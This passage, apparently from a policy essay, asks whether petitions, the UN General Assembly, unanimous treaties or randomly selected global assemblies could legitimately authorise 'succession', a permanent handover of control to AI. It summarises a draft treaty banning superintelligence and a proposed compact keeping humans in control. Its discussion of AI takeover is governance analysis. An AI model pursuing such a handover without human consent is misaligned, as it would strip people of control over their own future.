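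Five million signatures would be hard to collect, even though they represent only 0.06 percent of humanity. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had 133,000 by April 2026, less than 3 percent of that target. Signing could also be dangerous in an autocracy, where the government might obtain the list of names. A petition on AI would therefore probably attract most of its signatures from richer and freer countries, as online campaigns tend to do. Requiring signatures from every region would help, but only where people could sign safely.

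An initiative of this kind would let people raise the question of succession, but governments would still decide it. That is reasonable for a petition, since a few million self-selected signatories should not be able to decide for everyone. They could still make it harder for governments to avoid the subject while companies settled it.

### Every government, but not every person

The best argument for using the Assembly is that no other forum comes close to including every country. Small states can speak there on equal terms with the great powers, and succession would affect them as much as anyone. Equal votes also make some sense if peoples, as well as individuals, have a right to decide their own future. Abandoning the Assembly because it is imperfect might leave the decision to two governments and a few companies.

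The General Assembly's members are governments. An ambassador normally votes on instructions from a foreign ministry, and even in a democracy the ministry rarely asks parliament first, let alone the voters. Autocracies outnumber democracies, so many of those instructions come from rulers whom nobody freely elected. The Assembly can also accept a decision in which the people concerned had little say. In 1969, it took note of a vote that kept West Papua in Indonesia, though only about 1,000 handpicked Papuans had taken part.

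Sometimes a delegate does not even speak for the government in power. After the army seized Myanmar and the Taliban seized Afghanistan in 2021, the Assembly left the seats of both countries, together home to about 100 million people, with envoys of the fallen governments for years. This is defensible, since the new rulers had taken power by force, but the envoys could not commit their countries to anything.

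Counting populations as well as states would fix only part of the problem, because a government's vote may not reflect its people's opinion. A double majority would stop states with 9 percent of humanity from outvoting the rest, but the Chinese government's vote would then count for 1.4 billion people who had no say in it.

How much this matters depends on what the Assembly is asked to do. In a resolution in favour of succession, governments would be claiming to give up the future of eight billion people on their behalf. A resolution asking everyone to wait would be easier to defend, because the Assembly could repeal it the following year. If nearly all members supported it, it could also help a treaty or a customary rule to develop. The United States would probably vote against it, since President Trump has rejected every international scheme for governing AI.

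## Would the agreement of every state be enough?

In the General Assembly, some governments can outvote others. If a decision needed every state's agreement, India and Tuvalu could each block it, so it would no longer matter that they have one vote each. States already use treaties to make commitments that a majority cannot force on them. A treaty that every state joined would be the most familiar way to reach unanimous agreement.

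### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The rules for treaties are in a treaty of their own, which states adopted in 1969. As the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) sets out, there are usually five steps:

1. Governments negotiate the text. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their countries without any written authorisation.
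2. They adopt the text, which settles its wording. Every state that helped to draft it must agree, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those voting are normally enough.
3. They sign. A signature sometimes binds the state at once, but more often it only obliges the state not to undermine the treaty while it decides whether to join.
4. Each state ratifies the treaty, which confirms that it accepts the obligations. Its own law determines whether parliament has to approve first.
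5. The treaty enters into force on whatever terms it sets, such as a minimum number of ratifications. If it sets none, all the states that negotiated it must have accepted it.

A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. If 192 governments ratified a treaty authorising succession, they would gain no legal power over the 193rd, even though AI would replace its people too. Existing law therefore gives some support to requiring every state's agreement to such a treaty.

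States can also leave a treaty, either in the way it allows or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state can withdraw without that consent only if the drafters meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The right to withdraw makes joining much less risky, because a new government can undo its predecessor's mistake, and a state can leave when it thinks the others are cheating. In 2019, the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles that was supposed to last indefinitely, because it thought the other side was cheating.

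A state could withdraw only before succession, because afterwards there would be nothing to withdraw from, and a twelve-month notice period might last longer than the handover. The Convention also lets a state cancel its consent if another state deceived it or bribed its negotiator, or if it relied on a serious factual mistake, but these remedies are useful only if there is still a government to complain and someone with the power to put things right.

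### The treaty that every state joined

In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, and it entered into force in January 1989. The parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for much of their switch to alternatives. By September 2009, when East Timor became the 196th party, every member of the UN had joined.

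The Montreal Protocol shows that every state can agree to something important, but the conditions were unusually good. A few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, substitutes were available or on the way, and no country expected to gain power over the rest of the world by producing more of them.

Universal agreement also took 22 years, but the treaty worked in the meantime because it didn't need every state to join. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which also binds those who voted against the change, although they have so far always agreed without a vote. A treaty to restrain AI could begin in the same way, with the few states that have the most advanced AI companies, but a treaty authorising succession couldn't begin with only the states willing to join, because it would affect everyone at once.

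### Waiting for an annex

Governments have found it harder to agree on pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but more than eighteen months later no state is bound by it, because states cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens quickly, and would give them access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Many poorer countries regard this access as a condition for sharing, since they waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines.

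The annex was not ready for the Assembly in May 2026. According to the WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), governments gave themselves until a special session later that year or the next regular Assembly in May 2027. In September they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and about the role of laboratories and databases. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that the talks were calm and that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) shows that by 13 November governments were aiming for May 2027. If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature two years after it was adopted, and it will then need sixty ratifications to take effect. The United States left the WHO in January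 2026 and may never join the agreement.

This pace is a serious fault in a pandemic treaty, since the next outbreak may come first. (The same Assembly has postponed destroying the last smallpox virus for decades.) It would also be a serious fault in a treaty to restrain AI, but mostly an advantage in a treaty authorising succession.

### What a veto is worth

When a decision needs everyone's agreement, each participant has a veto they can sell. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any deputy could end the session by objecting, and everything the session had passed then lapsed. A deputy first used this *liberum veto* to break up a session in 1652. Over the next century it became common, often because a powerful nobleman or a foreign government had paid for it. During the thirty-year reign of King Augustus III, which began in 1733, only one parliament passed any laws. In 1764 Russia and Prussia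 agreed to protect the veto because it kept their neighbour weak. Poland abolished it in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

A holdout's bargaining power depends on how badly the others want the agreement. Suppose supporters of succession would pay up to $1 trillion for a treaty that all 193 UN members had to sign. Each government could demand nearly all of that money, because the treaty would fail without its signature. If they all did, their demands would total almost 193 times the money available, so the talks might well collapse.

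They might also succeed, which is more worrying. An equal share of the trillion would be about $5 billion, or dozens of times Tuvalu's annual national income. Anyone who expected to control the AI systems that took over would find that cheap. The Polish veto was supposed to protect every nobleman's liberty, but outsiders could buy it, and they could pay a government to approve a proposal just as easily as to block it.

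Even without bargaining, unanimity would be unlikely. If each of the 193 governments independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 14 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, it would be about 1 in 20,000. Real governments do not decide independently, since small states often follow a powerful ally. That makes unanimity more likely, but also weaker evidence that each state has judged the question for itself.

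A unanimity rule can block an agreement even when it covers only some states. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The American constitution avoided this problem in 1787 by letting nine of the thirteen states go ahead without the others.

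### Can a government consent for its people?

The moral argument for treating the agreement of every state as humanity's consent is that each government has the authority to make commitments for its people, and nearly everyone lives under a government. If all governments agree, nearly everyone has consented through a representative, and no people has had the decision forced on it by foreigners. Ordinary treaties already rely on this reasoning. A trade agreement binds citizens who voted against the government that signed it, and few of them deny its authority for that reason.

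In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane reject this argument even for ordinary institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They point out that many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such a state has no legitimacy, so its consent cannot confer any. About three quarters of humanity live under autocracies, so in a unanimous treaty, the consent given on behalf of most people would have this defect.

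Counting only the consent of democracies would help, but Buchanan and Keohane think it would still not be enough, because a weak democracy may have little real choice. They cite Richard Steinberg's study of the trade talks that created the WTO, in which poor countries accepted new rules because the alternatives were unattractive. The United States and the European Community had left the old trade agreement, so countries that wanted to keep their access to those markets had to join the new one.

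The law does little about pressure of this kind. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. During the drafting, a group of developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. If a small state agreed to succession to avoid losing its foreign aid, its consent would therefore probably be valid.

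Voters are also several steps removed from a treaty. They choose a parliament, which supports a government, which instructs a minister, who sends negotiators. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a chain can leave the public with only nominal influence. In Britain, the government can ratify most treaties without a vote in parliament, as long as the House of Commons does not object. A government that breaks its own country's rules for making treaties may still bind the country, because the Vienna Convention lets a state cancel its consent on this ground only if the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important.

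Some people have no government to consent for them. The UN's refugee agency counts about 4.4 million stateless people and believes the true number is much higher. Many are Rohingya, whom Myanmar refuses to recognise as citizens. Taiwan has 23 million people and an elected government, but most states do not recognise it, so every UN member could support a treaty without anyone having asked the Taiwanese.

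Even a freely elected government under no pressure might lack the right to consent to succession. People elect governments to run a country, and making treaties is part of that job. But no guardian has the right to agree to a child's death, even one with powers wide enough to sell the child's house to pay school fees. Locke thought legislators had no right to destroy the people who had appointed them, and the same reasoning applies to foreign ministers.

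A government could seek a special mandate by holding a referendum before it ratified, as Ireland has done for major European treaties. This would be an improvement in free countries. But the treaty would then get its authority from the referendums, and voters on the losing side would have the same complaint as the losers of a world vote.

International law might also make the treaty void, since states cannot opt out of certain basic norms by treaty. The UN's International Law Commission listed several in 2022, including the bans on genocide and crimes against humanity and the right of peoples to self-determination. A treaty authorising human extinction would almost certainly break at least one of them, and a permanent handover of control would seem to conflict with self-determination. However, the Vienna Convention allows a new norm of the same rank to replace an old one if the international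 community of states as a whole accepts it. Supporters could argue that a unanimous treaty proved this acceptance, in which case the law would again depend on what governments had a right to agree to.

### Should a dictator have a veto?

One objection to Buchanan and Keohane is that requiring every state's consent protects weak countries, whatever their governments are like, because powerful states would otherwise write the rules for everyone. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this protection doesn't justify giving tyrannies a "legitimacy veto" over valuable institutions. They add that weak states are a majority in most international bodies and have more to fear from what powerful countries do outside those bodies.

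This is a good answer for an institution the world needs, such as one that limits pollution or settles trade disputes, but it is much less convincing for succession. If a dictator blocks a climate treaty, the climate gets worse, whereas a dictator who blocked succession would only keep the question open. A person could reasonably insist that no state be overruled on succession while thinking that a dictator's consent counts for nothing. On that view, unanimity would be a necessary safeguard but would not authorise the decision.

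Another reply is that Buchanan and Keohane ask for too much. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and states did not agree to them under free and fair conditions. This is plausible for an institution that people can judge by its record and reform when it fails, but they could do neither with a treaty authorising succession.

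Buchanan and Keohane propose their own standard, which Karlsson Schaffer (2010) summarises and then criticises in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. According to this summary, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must meet certain minimum conditions, such as not violating basic human rights. It must also let people find out how it is doing. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge and revise even an institution's goals, and suggest that states might renew their consent periodically.

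A treaty authorising succession would fail their standard, though they were not writing about anything like it. States could not renew their consent after the handover, and nobody could revise the goals of the systems in charge. If the treaty allowed human extinction, it would also violate the right to physical security, which they count among the least controversial human rights.

### Treaties that would restrain AI

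A treaty can also prevent or at least delay succession. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) contains a full draft of one, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Each party would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, fewer than some leading models of 2025 needed. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 advanced AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 at the time, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors.

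The draft agreement is meant to have worldwide membership but could take effect without it. An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would at first be its only members, and both would have to approve its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If there was credible evidence that one of these countries was trying to build superintelligence, parties to the agreement could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

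Many of the countries that joined this treaty would therefore do so under pressure, and some that never joined would face force under it. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Similarly, Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution for restraining unjust wars does not lose its legitimacy because a state waging one objects to it. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. If the danger is much smaller, the treaty would let two powerful countries attack weaker ones over a technology that might have been safe.

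Leaving would be difficult too. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of chips, and it would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Withdrawal usually gives a state much more protection than this. But the country's people would still be there, and a later government could bargain for better terms. The Council would also have to invite all the parties to a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working.

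The draft is weakest on how the ban would end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success on problems of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They do not suggest a vote or any other form of public approval, although they quote the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for strong public buy-in. The Council can amend the agreement by itself, so the governments of about a fifth of humanity could lift the ban for everyone. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally does not bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty can set a different rule, as this draft does.

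If the ban was the only thing preventing succession, lifting it might amount to a succession decision. A safer rule would let the Council tighten the limits by itself but require every party's agreement to remove them. One government could then keep the ban in place after it had stopped being useful. But the parties could keep negotiating, and the draft already allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

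A newer proposal has more political support but less detail. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
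- governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, "always" would rule out succession forever, even if everyone alive later wanted it. In practice, no government could bind its successors, who could abandon a political declaration or withdraw from a treaty. This makes the principle easier to defend, since governments that adopted it would leave the choice to later generations.

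The Prime Minister's Office did not specify whether the compact would be a binding treaty. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Most countries in Asia and Latin America are not members. Even if the whole G20 accepted the compact, getting the agreement of every state would require a further stage, such as a treaty open to every country.

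## How well did the 2021 Global Assembly represent the world?

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by sortition, a lottery designed to make the group resemble a whole population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly does not leave succession to governments, as a treaty would, or need free voting in countries that do not allow it, as a fair world referendum would. Political theorists proposed a global assembly in 2011, as De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues recount in *The Global Climate Assembly*. The theorists thought the United States and China might find it less threatening than an elected world parliament.

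In 2021, a group of specialists in public participation organised the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis without a request from any government. It brought together 100 people to discuss how humanity could deal with climate change and the loss of nature fairly and effectively. The assembly could only give advice, but it was the first real test of whether people chosen by lottery can represent everyone alive.

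### Drawing places, then people

The organisers had no list of the world's people, so they drew places first. Their own account, Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, and the main evaluation, by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe four steps:

1. In mid-2021 a computer program picked 100 points on the map, using NASA data on population density. Crowded areas had a higher chance of selection, with a cap to stop populous countries from getting too many points.
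2. The organisers found a "community host" near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group.
3. Each host looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, mainly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, since these methods also reach people without a phone or a formal address. Hosts were supposed to find four people who thought climate change was an emergency and two who did not.
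4. A second lottery took one person per point from the resulting pool of 675, so that the 100 members together matched the world by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

The match was close on nearly everything the organisers measured.

| Characteristic | World target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
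| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Do not think so | 33.1% | 32% |

The age targets describe people aged 15 and over, so the assembly did not try to represent younger children.

Members came from 49 countries and territories. China and India had 18 each, in line with their populations, and the United States had five. About 78 percent of humanity lives in those 49 places. The other 22 percent, including everyone in Mexico, Japan and Vietnam, had no member from their own country. Several of the places most exposed to climate change also had no member, among them Haiti, the Bahamas, Puerto Rico and the Pacific islands.

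The lottery was working as intended when it selected no one from small island nations. Each of the 100 members represented about 79 million people, so an island nation of 100,000 could expect a member roughly once in 800 assemblies.

### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met on Zoom for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. English was the common language, and 64 percent of members needed a translator. Hosts arranged translation, equipment and internet connections, and every member received $600.

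A committee of nine advisers chose the question and the speakers and prepared an information booklet. Members studied the science and some possible futures and drafted a "People's Declaration". After following the UN climate conference in Glasgow (COP26), they revised the text and approved it by majority vote.

Curato and colleagues watched sessions, analysed a sample of transcripts and surveyed the members six times. Response rates were between 70 and 96 percent for most of the surveys, but only 27 percent for one. The evaluation's main text mentions 48 interviews, but its appendix lists 63, 13 of them with members. The evaluators sought out members who lived in difficult conditions and interviewed them in their first languages. This was a good way to find out how the assembly failed people, but it cannot show how common each failure was.

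The evaluation was not fully independent. Its lead author, Nicole Curato, had chaired a committee that advised the organisers, and her research centre at the University of Canberra was one of the assembly's founding partners. Another evaluator had worked as a notetaker. Someone filed a misconduct complaint about Curato's two roles, but an external assessor found no case to pursue, and the Australian Research Council agreed. These ties gave the evaluators some reason to judge the project leniently, so their criticisms are more convincing than their praise.

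### Friends, teachers and translators

Recruitment was less random than the two lotteries suggest. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some members described their hosts as friends, and others knew them from language courses or from working together in civil society groups. Hosts often had little choice, because lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, a host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, and hosts in authoritarian countries struggled to invite random people to a political event.

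Curato and colleagues point out that in a close-knit community a host will know almost everyone anyway. That is true of a village but less so of a city, where a host's acquaintances may be quite unlike other residents. The second lottery could correct only for the characteristics it measured. If all of a host's candidates were friends from the same campaign group, choosing one of the right age and education would not make that person typical in other ways. The evaluators do not estimate how many members knew their hosts, so the size of the bias is unknown.

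Many members treated the sessions as a class. They saw the facilitator as a teacher and the experts as the people with the answers, and some facilitators asked each person to respond in turn. A member from Central Africa trusted what the experts and facilitators said, but not what other members said. Members said they learned a great deal, and many had joined to learn.

Assembly members seldom challenged the evidence or each other. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. Ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, was one of the topics members discussed most fully, and it became a core part of the Declaration, but they hardly examined how their recommendation would work in practice.

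Translation quality varied widely. Some translators explained the context well, while others reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that another member's translator was giving opinions she had not expressed. English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate.

The advisers also influenced what members talked about. They focused on action within the next five years, so they set aside ideas such as degrowth, the view that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth. They paid much more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters most to many poor countries. Most of the experts spoke in recorded videos, so members had few chances to question them.

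The members' discussions had much the same gaps. They mostly called for faster and fairer action within existing political and economic systems, and few questioned capitalism. Curato and colleagues conjecture that the advisers' choices partly explain this. Another possible reason is that few ordinary people want to abolish economic growth. The absence of climate denial is harder to explain this way, because 32 of the 100 members had said climate change was not a global crisis. Some may only have objected to the word "crisis" or felt they knew too little to answer, but one would still expect a few doubts to come up.

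An assembly can therefore match the world's population closely and still hear only some of the world's opinions. This would be a serious problem in an assembly on succession. If its advisers dismissed permanent refusal as unrealistic, or treated every future under AI control as a catastrophe, members might never properly discuss a view that much of humanity holds.

### What reached the Glasgow conference

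On 1 November 2021, members read out a draft of the Declaration by video link at a public event at COP26. They approved the final text in December. The organisers also spoke at five events in the area reserved for accredited participants, but not in the negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and COP26 president Alok Sharma endorsed the assembly.

Negotiators had no duty to consider the Declaration, and Curato and colleagues found "little evidence" that it influenced climate policy. Two of the organisers, Claire Mellier and Rich Wilson, acknowledged in a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment that its impact on COP26 was probably limited. The Declaration was too general to fit any specific item under negotiation, and the organisers knew much more about running assemblies than about climate diplomacy.

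An assembly without formal power can still influence the public if people see its members as like themselves but with more time to think, though people have to hear about it first. The evaluators found 56 online articles in English about the Global Assembly, and about 7,800 people had watched the recording of its launch event by April 2023.

The effect on the members was much clearer. Of those who answered the survey, 97 percent found the experience very or quite valuable. Some became activists, and one left their job to work for an environmental group.

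On their website, the organisers had presented the assembly as a way to influence COP26, but in their later report they called it a pilot meant to prove that a global assembly was possible, which it did. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) argues that any successor needs a clearer idea of what influence would mean and which institutions it should be connected to.

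### The second assembly, in 2026

The Iswe Foundation, one of the organisations behind the 2021 assembly, convened a successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly. Its members discussed how to feed everyone while dealing with climate change, and the organisers worked with the Brazilian government, which presided over the 2025 climate conference. *The Civic Assembly*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes the method, which kept the two lotteries but changed some of the rules.

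| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | At least 60 |
| Candidates sought near each point | 4 to 6 | 5 to 10 |
| Extra weight for places vulnerable to climate change | None | Slight |
| Time together, online | 68 hours | 42 hours |
| Result | People's Declaration | 22 Calls to Action |

The new weighting addresses the criticism that the 2021 lottery missed the places most at risk, but it slightly lowers everyone else's chance of selection. This is reasonable for climate change, which harms some countries far more than others, but it would be hard to justify for succession, because people everywhere would lose control of their future at once.

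Wilson, who works for the Iswe Foundation, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that all 22 calls won at least 85 percent support. Members wanted at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices. They also voted to phase down industrial animal farming, and support for this moved by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities.

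Wilson takes this as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves, given time and evidence. That may be so, but one-sided evidence could also produce a change of that size, and the 85 percent support could partly reflect the politeness that evaluators saw in 2021. In *We need to reclaim the 'system-disrupting' power of deliberative democracy*, an International IDEA interview from before the assembly, Mellier said that the most valuable discussions are about hard trade-offs. Subsidies and livestock certainly involve such trade-offs, so the members may well have disagreed more openly this time.

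Only someone who studied the second assembly's sessions could tell whether it fixed the problems of the first, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared yet. Independent evaluators may be hard to find. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance*, the group that advised on the second assembly's methods included Azucena Morán, who helped to evaluate the first, as well as a member and a regional coordinator from 2021. Involving people who know what went wrong is sensible, but they should not also judge whether they fixed it.

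According to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, the organisers presented the recommendations at London Climate Action Week in June 2026 and hope to feed them into the UN climate talks. Brazil's support gives them a better connection to those talks than the first assembly had. Wilson names no government that has changed a policy as a result, and writes that it is now up to governments whether to listen.

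### What money and time could fix

Many of the faults in 2021 came from haste. The organisers had about three months between drawing the map points and opening the first session, and one recalled having no time even to discuss how different people learn. With more time and money, they could train translators, check how hosts recruit, and put a researcher in each group to answer questions. They could also teach members how to question experts, and invite experts who disagree with one another. Curato and colleagues recommend much of this, as well as a proper budget for evaluation, for which the first assembly had set aside nothing.

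The evaluators thought that better design could not solve other problems, because these came from inequalities outside the assembly. Hosts lent tablets and kept their offices open at night, but they could not give a village a phone signal or steady electricity. The $600 helped people who could take time off, but a casual worker who misses a day may not get hired again, and a farmer who misses the wrong day can lose a season's crop. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to the next village for her sessions, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In some places, going out in the evening was dangerous or broke a curfew.

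Language is partly a problem of this kind too. Better translators would make fewer mistakes, but members who depended on them would still hear the discussion through someone else. The evaluators suggest letting people who share a language meet separately. This would help, but people from different parts of the world would have less contact with each other.

Some of these limits apply only to online meetings. The 2021 organisers had to work online because of the pandemic. A better-funded assembly could bring everyone to one place for several weeks, with reliable electricity and professional interpreters, but it would lose people who cannot leave their children or their fields for that long, and those whose governments will not let them travel. No budget could guarantee that members from authoritarian countries would say what they thought if they expected to be punished for it at home.

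## Can a randomly selected assembly bind everyone else?

The 2021 Global Assembly could only give advice, and it had little visible effect on governments. Some political theorists want assemblies chosen by lot to make national laws, and much of their argument would also apply to a world assembly. But an assembly with the power to approve succession would let a few hundred unelected people give up the future of eight billion.

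### The case for binding power

Supporters of binding power argue that a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, while elections favour people with money, education, contacts and the confidence to campaign. They add that the members resemble the public more closely than politicians do, so they should reach roughly the conclusions the public would reach with the same evidence and time to think.

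The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore is the best-known defender of giving randomly selected assemblies binding power. Her book *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes that a large assembly drawn by lot should make laws, while the public sends it ideas through petitions and an online forum. In *Politics Without Politicians*, a 2026 interview with Chwalisz, she said that purely advisory assemblies are weak and easy to capture, and that they let politicians create the illusion of sharing power.

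One of her examples of binding power is Michigan, where a commission of 13 ordinary voters, chosen by lottery from applicants, drew the state's electoral maps in 2021. The maps became law without a vote in the legislature, but Michigan's voters had given the commission that authority when they created it by referendum. Courts could still correct the commission's mistakes, and a federal court later ordered new maps for several districts around Detroit.

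In a 2022 symposium on her book, Landemore wrote that a system that uses a lottery also needs referendums to be legitimate as a whole. She reasoned that a lottery treats people equally over time, as different people take their turn, but leaves nearly everyone out of any particular decision.

Taking turns would achieve little in a world assembly, because an adult would have about a one in 100,000 chance of ever serving if 1,000 new members served each year. It would achieve nothing for a decision about succession, which no later assembly could reconsider. Landemore's own theory is therefore a reason to deny an assembly the final say.

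### What is blind about deferring to an assembly?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that binding assemblies require "blind deference" from everyone else. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines this as deferring to someone with no reason to expect them to decide as you would if you had the relevant information and had thought about the question. She compares it to choosing a candidate by tossing a coin. Deferring to a party you know little about is not blind in this sense if you have some reason to think it shares your values.

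An assembly that mirrors the public will include people who share your values and people who don't. Unless its members all agree, you have no more reason to expect your side to be in the majority than in the minority. You also did not choose the members and cannot remove them. The law professor Ethan Leib pressed this last point in Mansbridge's symposium, but Lafont thinks even a right of removal would not be enough. She argues that people who let a dictator decide everything do not live in a democracy just because they could withdraw their permission.

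In her example, a majority approves editing the genes of human embryos, and you accept the verdict because you think majorities are usually right. You still don't know whether to conclude that the technique is harmless, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that embryos matter less than you believed, so you can obey the decision without being able to endorse it as your own. An assembly might similarly approve succession because its members expected AI to build a better civilisation, or because they thought humanity was doomed anyway. Someone who rejected both reasons would have to give up their future because of a belief they thought false.

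The philosopher Robert Goodin described a citizen who accepts majority rule because of Rae and Taylor's result that it gives people their own way most often. Lafont concedes that this citizen is not deferring blindly. A supporter of lotteries could use the same argument, since a large random sample usually votes as the whole public would. But succession would be a single decision, so getting one's way most often is as little reassurance here as in a world vote.

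Another reply is to give the public a second chance to object. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that people could examine a proposal before it became law. People would then defer less blindly to the assembly, but only because it would no longer be deciding alone.

In 2024 Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended the criticism in their book *The Lottocratic Mentality*. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues's *The Oasis and the Mirage*, they argue that an equal chance of ruling is different from political equality. Voters exercise power together when they choose between parties, whereas a lottery gives each person a tiny chance to exercise power over everyone else. They also accuse supporters of lotteries of assuming, as populists do, that the people have one set of interests that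 any typical group can express.

Pénigaud de Mourgues, who has observed two French assemblies and written a paper with Landemore, thinks this is unfair. He writes that nobody would say "You must obey me, because I am like you", and that an assembly could get its authority only from the public's consent, which it would have to earn by explaining itself. This is a good defence of lotteries in general, but it means that resembling the public does not by itself give an assembly the right to rule. He wants societies to settle the matter by experimenting with different ways of sharing power, but they could not experiment this way with succession.

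Landemore disagrees with Lafont and Urbinati less about the final decision than about elections. Lafont and Urbinati would let citizens propose and ratify some laws, with an assembly choosing and amending the measures on the ballot. Landemore also wants referendums on central issues. Neither position supports letting an assembly approve succession without asking everyone else.

### How often would the sample be wrong?

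Even if everyone invited accepts, nobody changes their mind and the lottery is perfectly random, an assembly can misrepresent public opinion by chance. If 45 percent of humanity favours a proposal, an assembly of 100 will have 45 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. About 13 percent of such assemblies would have the 51 supporters needed for a majority. With 1,000 members, the average is 450 and the standard deviation is only about 16, so a majority in favour is very unlikely.

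| Support among humanity | Chance of a majority among 100 members | Chance among 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 45% | 13% | Less than 0.1% |
| 48% | 31% | 10% |
| 49% | 38% | 25% |

Requiring a two-thirds vote would cut this 13 percent risk to less than one in 100,000, but the same problem would arise when public support was close to the new threshold. If 60 percent of humanity favoured succession, an assembly of 100 would reach the required 67 votes about 9 percent of the time.

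A small assembly is also likely to include no one from some small groups. A group forming 0.5 percent of humanity has about 41 million people, roughly the population of Canada. The chance that none of them is among 100 randomly selected members is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61 percent. In an assembly of 1,000, it falls to 0.7 percent. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but they would have to decide which groups qualify, and a single member could not represent all the disagreements within a group.

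### What a larger assembly cannot fix

Most people who receive an invitation to a citizens' assembly say no. The political scientist Christopher Achen reports in Mansbridge's symposium that about 80 percent refused in Iceland and well over 90 percent in Canada and the Netherlands. Well-educated people had more than double their proportionate share of seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands.

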